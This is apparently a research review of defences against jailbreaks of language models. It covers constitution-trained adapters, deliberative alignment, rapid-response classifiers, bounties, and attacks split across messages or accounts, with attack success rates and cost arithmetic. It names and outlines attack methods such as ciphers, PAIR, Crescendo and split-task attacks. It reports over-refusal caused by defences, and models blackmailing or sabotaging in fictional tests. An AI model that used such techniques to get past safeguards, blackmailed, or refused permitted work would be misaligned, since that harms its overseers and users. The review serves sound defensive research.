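In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) first trained small add-ons for language models on successful jailbreaks and refused harmful requests, but these gave poor protection against unseen jailbreaks. This failure led them to try training data that contained no jailbreaks or harmful requests. Training on attacks can generalize better than it did in their case, since the much larger WildJailbreak set protected a model against jailbreaks from other sources.

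They started from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude. This is a long document about values and conduct, not the list of harmful and harmless content behind Anthropic's classifiers. Claude Opus 5 turned it into training data in four steps:

1. It extracted principles from each section of the constitution.
2. It invented situations that put each principle under pressure.
3. It wrote a document about each situation, either a conversation in which a user asks an assistant for advice on a hard decision or a story about an AI character that acts on the principle. It then revised the documents to make them more realistic and closer to the constitution.
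4. It scored each document for quality and for agreement with the constitution, and the researchers discarded the weak ones.

This produced about 18,000 documents. The researchers also made a control set in nearly the same way from a handbook about careful work that says nothing about values. They trained one add-on on each set and subtracted the second from the first:

new weights = W + α × (C − K)

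W is the model's original weights, C is the change learned from the constitution documents, K is the change learned from the control documents, and α sets how strongly the difference between C and K is applied. Subtracting K from C removes what the two sets of documents have in common, such as their writing style. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the result has only about 426,000 numbers. A developer can raise α for a suspicious user without retraining the model.

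The table shows attack success rates on that model. The adapter figures are averages over three training runs, and the safety instruction is a short reminder to refuse harmful requests.

| Attack | No added defense | Safety instruction | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording in the past tense | 35% | 12% | 13% |
| Request inside computer code | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Invented scenario with altered spelling | 24% | 4% | 1% |
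| Templates by a jailbreaker known as Pliny | 56% | 36% | 1% |
| Up to 75 random variations | 76% | 16% | 13% |
| PAIR, which rewrites the request repeatedly | 44% | 26% | 3% |
| Crescendo, a conversation that builds up | 99% | 96% | 75% |
| ActorAttack, a conversation that builds up | 95% | 90% | 59% |

The adapter helped against every attack, including ones that look nothing like advice or stories. The content of the constitution clearly mattered, because training on the control documents alone raised PAIR's success rate from 44% to about 99%. But a written instruction, which takes almost no effort to add, did about as well against several single-message attacks. The instruction stopped helping when long passages from books separated it from the attack, while the adapter kept working.

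Most attacks that built up over a conversation still succeeded against the adapter. The adapter also made the model refuse more harmless requests, with refusals rising from 5% to 24% on one set and from 76% to 85% on a harder one. The model's score on a coding test fell from 46% to 25%. A variant that adjusts the model's internal state instead of its weights lost only about 8 points on coding and gave similar average protection against conversational attacks.

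Some of the protection may be reluctance to answer. The training run that best resisted attack conversations also increased refusals on the first set of harmless requests by 35 points, compared with 7 for the run that increased them least. But reluctance can't explain everything, because the adapter stopped more attack conversations than a simpler method that pushes the model toward refusing, even when both refused harmless requests at the same rate. The researchers tested only models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the effects on the three other models were somewhat smaller and less consistent.

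Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build the training data. The goal was to stop Claude from blackmailing people or sabotaging work in fictional tests. Training on about 30 million tokens of scenarios very similar to the tests, in which the assistant behaved well, reduced the misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant also explained its values in the scenarios, training on 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%. Just 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas worked equally well.

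These tests measured what Claude did on its own initiative, not whether users could trick it, so they don't show whether good examples of principled advice also protect against jailbreaks. If they do, a training set could cover a smaller variety of attacks. Kutasov and colleagues themselves consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem such as one specific jailbreak.

### Reasoning about a written policy

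A model that works out what a user wants before answering could, in principle, apply a rule to an attack that nobody anticipated. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o1 model to do this. A model receives a request with the relevant safety policy and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A judge given the policy filters the results. OpenAI then removes the policy text and trains on the remaining examples, so that the model learns to recall the policy without seeing it in the prompt. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that follow the policy.

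Deliberative alignment needs a written policy and requests labeled by type of harm, but no human-written answers. OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. *On Deliberative Alignment*, a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, objects that the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests were essentially designed for models that don't deliberate. The tests therefore don't show how well o1 would resist attacks aimed at its reasoning.

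This method should work well on encodings, because a model that decodes a message can then apply the same policy as it would to plain English. In one example from OpenAI's announcement, o1 decodes a request written in a simple cipher, recognizes that the user wants to avoid the police, and refuses. One example can't show how often this works, and the announcement doesn't separate its results by attack family.

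Reasoning may not remove the need for encoded examples. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) gave models a rule to ignore text in a picture, then altered the picture to make them break it. The rule made the attack much harder on a model trained extensively on altered images, but not on one without such training. The researchers conclude that reasoning helps more when the training data resembles the components of the attack. By analogy, a policy wouldn't help with a cipher that the model can't read reliably.

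The clearest evidence on semantic attacks comes from OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). The researchers varied how long o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned, without training them on the attacks. Attack success fell toward zero as reasoning increased on many tasks with clear rules, such as solving an arithmetic problem while ignoring an inserted instruction to give a wrong answer. However, a little extra reasoning sometimes made an attack work better at first.

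Letting the model reason longer did not reliably stop attacks on ordinary safety policies. A program that kept rewording harmful requests often found a version that didn't clearly break the policy, and its success rate did not fall as the model's reasoning time increased. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time but can't fix a vague one. People also disagreed about whether some of the model's answers were harmful, so a clearer policy might help more than additional examples or computation. The judge analogy distinguishes clear rules from unclear ones rather than encodings from semantic attacks, but rewording is well suited to exploiting unclear rules.

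Reasoning alone, without training on a policy, gives mixed results. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) compared three open reasoning models with similar models that don't reason. Role-play succeeded 42% of the time on the reasoning models and 38% on the others. An automated attack that explores many rewordings succeeded 63% of the time on the reasoning models and 31% on the others, but this gap wasn't consistent. The attack succeeded more often on two of the reasoning models than on their counterparts, and less often on the third. The paired models also differed in other ways, so these figures can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

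Training a model to reason can weaken its existing refusals. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that plain harmful requests succeeded less than 5% of the time on several models, but 60% to 95% of the time on versions trained to reason about subjects such as mathematics and code. In 20% to 60% of these successes, the model's own reasoning led it to comply.

The reasoning a user sees may also have little to do with whether a model refuses. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied four open models. A simple classifier, given a model's internal state before any visible reasoning, could predict with up to 88% accuracy whether the model would refuse, when refusals and compliance counted equally. Turning reasoning on left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. It never improved both sides of the trade-off, because each model's refusals of harmful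 and harmless requests rose or fell together.

Ri and colleagues also tested existing methods for encouraging deliberation and found that they mostly increased over-refusal. OpenAI compared much larger models trained in different ways, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Ri and colleagues also chose harder harmful prompts because the models they tested already did nearly perfectly on the standard ones. Still, a developer can't assume that teaching a small model to reason about policy won't make it refuse harmless requests more often.

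Small models often learn to reason about safety from the answers of larger ones. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small models this way and found that they kept some unsafe habits from before the training. When a model gave one harmful answer, most of its other attempts at the same request were often safe. The researchers therefore generated eight answers to each request and chose the one least like the original model's answers. This reduced attack success by about 28% on role-play jailbreaks and 31% on WildJailbreak, so most of the semantic attacks that had succeeded still worked. The method also lowered scores on general knowledge and mathematics by about a tenth.

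Developers may also need to hide a model's reasoning. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found that longer reasoning made small open models more robust when attackers couldn't see it, but less robust when they could.

### Learning from a few cases

A developer can also wait for a new attack to appear and then react quickly. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* with six kinds of jailbreak. They took one successful example of each, had a model write 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests, and trained a version of Llama Guard on the results and harmless questions.

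New attacks of the same kinds succeeded 99.6% less often than before. The researchers also tested altered versions, which succeeded 93.6% less often. These alterations show how far the protection had to stretch:

| Kind of attack in training | What changed in the altered version |
|---|---|
| Repeated rewording by a model (PAIR) | Added translated words, misspellings and random characters |
| Request inside a table or program | Moved the request into a paragraph |
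| Instruction to add a warning instead of refusing | Also asked for an agreeable opening |
| Long list of fabricated examples | Used more examples |
| Conversation that builds up | Encoded the user's messages |
| Cipher | Used a different cipher |

None of these is a new family of attack, and half of them add or change an encoding. The test therefore provides little evidence about protection against a new form of persuasion. All the attacks also came from a static test set, and attackers who knew about the new classifier might have found ways around it.

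Most of the improvement came from the imitations. Averaged over both tests, attacks succeeded 12% of the time when the researchers trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, and about 1.3% of the time when they used 1,000 imitations of each.

Using a model to imitate known attacks could bring back the bias toward attacks that are easy to multiply. The model that wrote the imitations sometimes lost the harmful request, in encodings as well as semantic attacks. One encoded message was supposed to ask how to hack into a secure network, but it decodes to a muddled question about ensuring secure access to one. Another imitation was supposed to ask for a bomb but asked for a device to warn neighbors of an emergency. A developer can avoid this drift in ciphers by having a program encode requests that people have already labeled harmful, but a person or a model has to check the meaning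 of each new rewording.

However, the results don't show a large bias. Two of the six kinds were repeated rewording and conversations that build up, and each kind got the same number of imitations. If all six kinds had equal weight and every remaining success had come from one of them, that kind's average success rate would still have been only about 8%. One example was evidently enough to recognize each of these methods. It may not be enough for a broader family, such as persuasion in general, because imitations of one argument may not resemble the next argument.

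A more serious bias may come from what developers notice. Peng and colleagues assume that someone can identify a successful jailbreak after the fact, which is easier for a message in Morse code than for six innocent-looking questions. The method then generates more examples of the attacks that were easiest to detect. It also gives no protection before the first successful attack, so it suits harms that take many attempts better than harms that need only one answer.

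The researchers adjusted the classifier to keep its refusal rate on the training data constant, and refusals of ordinary questions rose only slightly in testing. But the harmless training and test questions came from the same collection of user conversations, and the test didn't focus on harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks, which a classifier trained on imitations is most likely to block. Anthropic's quick response to the code-fixing technique against Claude Fable 5 had this kind of side effect on ordinary programmers.

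If the new threat is a kind of harmful content rather than a new way to disguise it, the developer may not need an example. Sharma and colleagues point out that a developer can add a category to the written list behind a constitutional classifier and generate new training data from it.

### Paying people to find scarce examples

Bounties and expert testers can provide the first example that a rapid response needs. Anthropic's first classifier program offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and the human contest run by Nasr and colleagues had $20,000 in prizes. This money pays for successful discoveries, not individual training examples. If a developer paid $15,000 for one jailbreak and made 1,000 imitations, each imitation would cost about $15 before checking, but together they might add only one new idea.

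Finding attacks by hand becomes more expensive as defenses improve. About 1,700 hours of attacks on Anthropic's most recent classifier system produced one high-risk finding. At an assumed $50 an hour, that time was worth about $85,000. Bounties usually pay only for results, so participants who find nothing bear much of this cost and may stop taking part if success becomes too rare.

Most prompts from such programs also make poor training examples, as the sample from Anthropic's first program showed. The developer still has to separate real attacks from requests that no longer have a harmful purpose.

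Paying people to find jailbreaks doesn't guarantee that they will submit semantic attacks. Most of the bug-bounty jailbreaks in Zhu and colleagues' catalogue used ciphers. One likely reason is that a prize for a universal jailbreak favors templates that work on any question, and ciphers fit that requirement well. Someone who spends a day persuading a model to answer a single question may earn nothing. A developer that wants examples of persuasion or gradual escalation could offer a separate prize for them that doesn't require universality.

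Training on the findings from bounties can cause over-refusal, though bounties alone don't. Bounties also miss attacks that skilled people would rather use or sell than report. Peng and colleagues note that early warnings are most useful when well-meaning people find most of the weaknesses and use methods similar to those of malicious attackers.

### Looking beyond one message

When an attacker splits a request into innocent pieces, more examples of the pieces won't help, because each piece on its own should be answered. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) presents a test of this problem with 253 harmful tasks for AI agents. A model broke each task into three to nine smaller ones, six on average, so that no single piece contained both the action and the details that made it harmful. Sending an email, for example, is harmless until someone specifies a fraudulent message and a victim. To check that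 the pieces looked harmless, the researchers ran three guard classifiers on each piece separately and compared a sample of the labels with human judgments.

A model can split whole projects into pieces automatically, so this kind of compositional attack is not necessarily hard to mass-produce anymore. However, the researchers designed the tasks to be easy to split, and other harmful projects may not divide as neatly. Giving a defense enough of the pieces together to learn from is the harder problem for a developer.

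Some arithmetic shows why this helps and why it may not be enough. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is attempting a split attack, and that each piece is three times as likely to come from an attacker as from an ordinary user. If the pieces are independent evidence, then

odds of an attack after n pieces = (1 ÷ 9,999) × 3ⁿ

The chance that the user is an attacker rises from about 0.03% after one piece to about 7% after six. A system that blocked everyone at this point would still be wrong about 93% of the time. The true chance would usually be even lower because real pieces are not independent. A chemistry student who asks one question about a reaction, for example, is likely to ask several more.

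A developer could ask for more information or send the conversation to a stronger classifier instead of refusing at once. Anthropic's exchange classifier, which reads the input and the answer together, refused less ordinary traffic than the older design, which suggests that giving a classifier more context doesn't have to increase over-refusal.

A defense that examines one conversation at a time can miss an attack spread over several. Combining the conversations from each account would help, but an attacker with two accounts could put three pieces of the attack in each. In the example above, neither account would then have more than a 0.3% chance of belonging to an attacker. Linking accounts would recover some of the lost evidence, but the developer would have to store and compare more of what its users write, and innocent people who share a workplace or a project would be grouped with one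 another.

### Where the next dollar should go

The earlier budget model can help developers choose between these approaches. In that model, one more dollar lowers an attack family's success rate by roughly success ÷ (price × k), where k reflects the variety that training has to cover. The next dollar is therefore best spent on a family that still succeeds often and has either cheap examples or little variety. Once a model resists familiar ciphers, spending more on them usually achieves little because they already rarely succeed, even though their examples cost almost nothing.

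An example based on principles can help against several families at once, so its benefits add up:

benefit per dollar = (1 ÷ price) × sum of (success ÷ k) over all families

Suppose five families of attack succeed equally often, and an example of principled conduct costs as much to produce as an example of an attack. The principled example is more useful overall if it is more than a fifth as effective against each family as a direct example would be. If only one family still succeeds, the principled example has to be as effective as the direct one. Training on principles is therefore most useful when a developer has many gaps or doesn't know where they are, while direct training is better for a known jailbreak. The comparison should also count any increase in over-refusal or loss of ability, which would be large for the adapters.

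When an attacker splits a request across several messages, more training examples won't help a classifier that reads each message separately, because the other parts of the request are missing from its input. Developers should first spend money on giving the classifier more of those messages at once, and only then on training it with complete sets.

Bounties have a high fixed cost. Suppose a developer pays $15,000 to discover a new family of attacks that succeeds 90% of the time, then buys 3,000 imitations at $0.05 each, with k = 1,000. Training on them lowers the family's success rate to about 4%, at a total cost of $15,150. In the budget model's main case, semantic attacks succeeded 39% of the time and price times k was 1,000. Training on those known attacks gives a better return per dollar than searching for a new family until their success rate falls to about 6%, which would take roughly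 another $1,900.

This comparison gives each attack family equal weight and assumes that the search for a new one succeeds. A search that might find nothing is worth less. But an attacker who already knows the new family has no reason to use any other, so a developer worried about its most capable attackers should start searching earlier.
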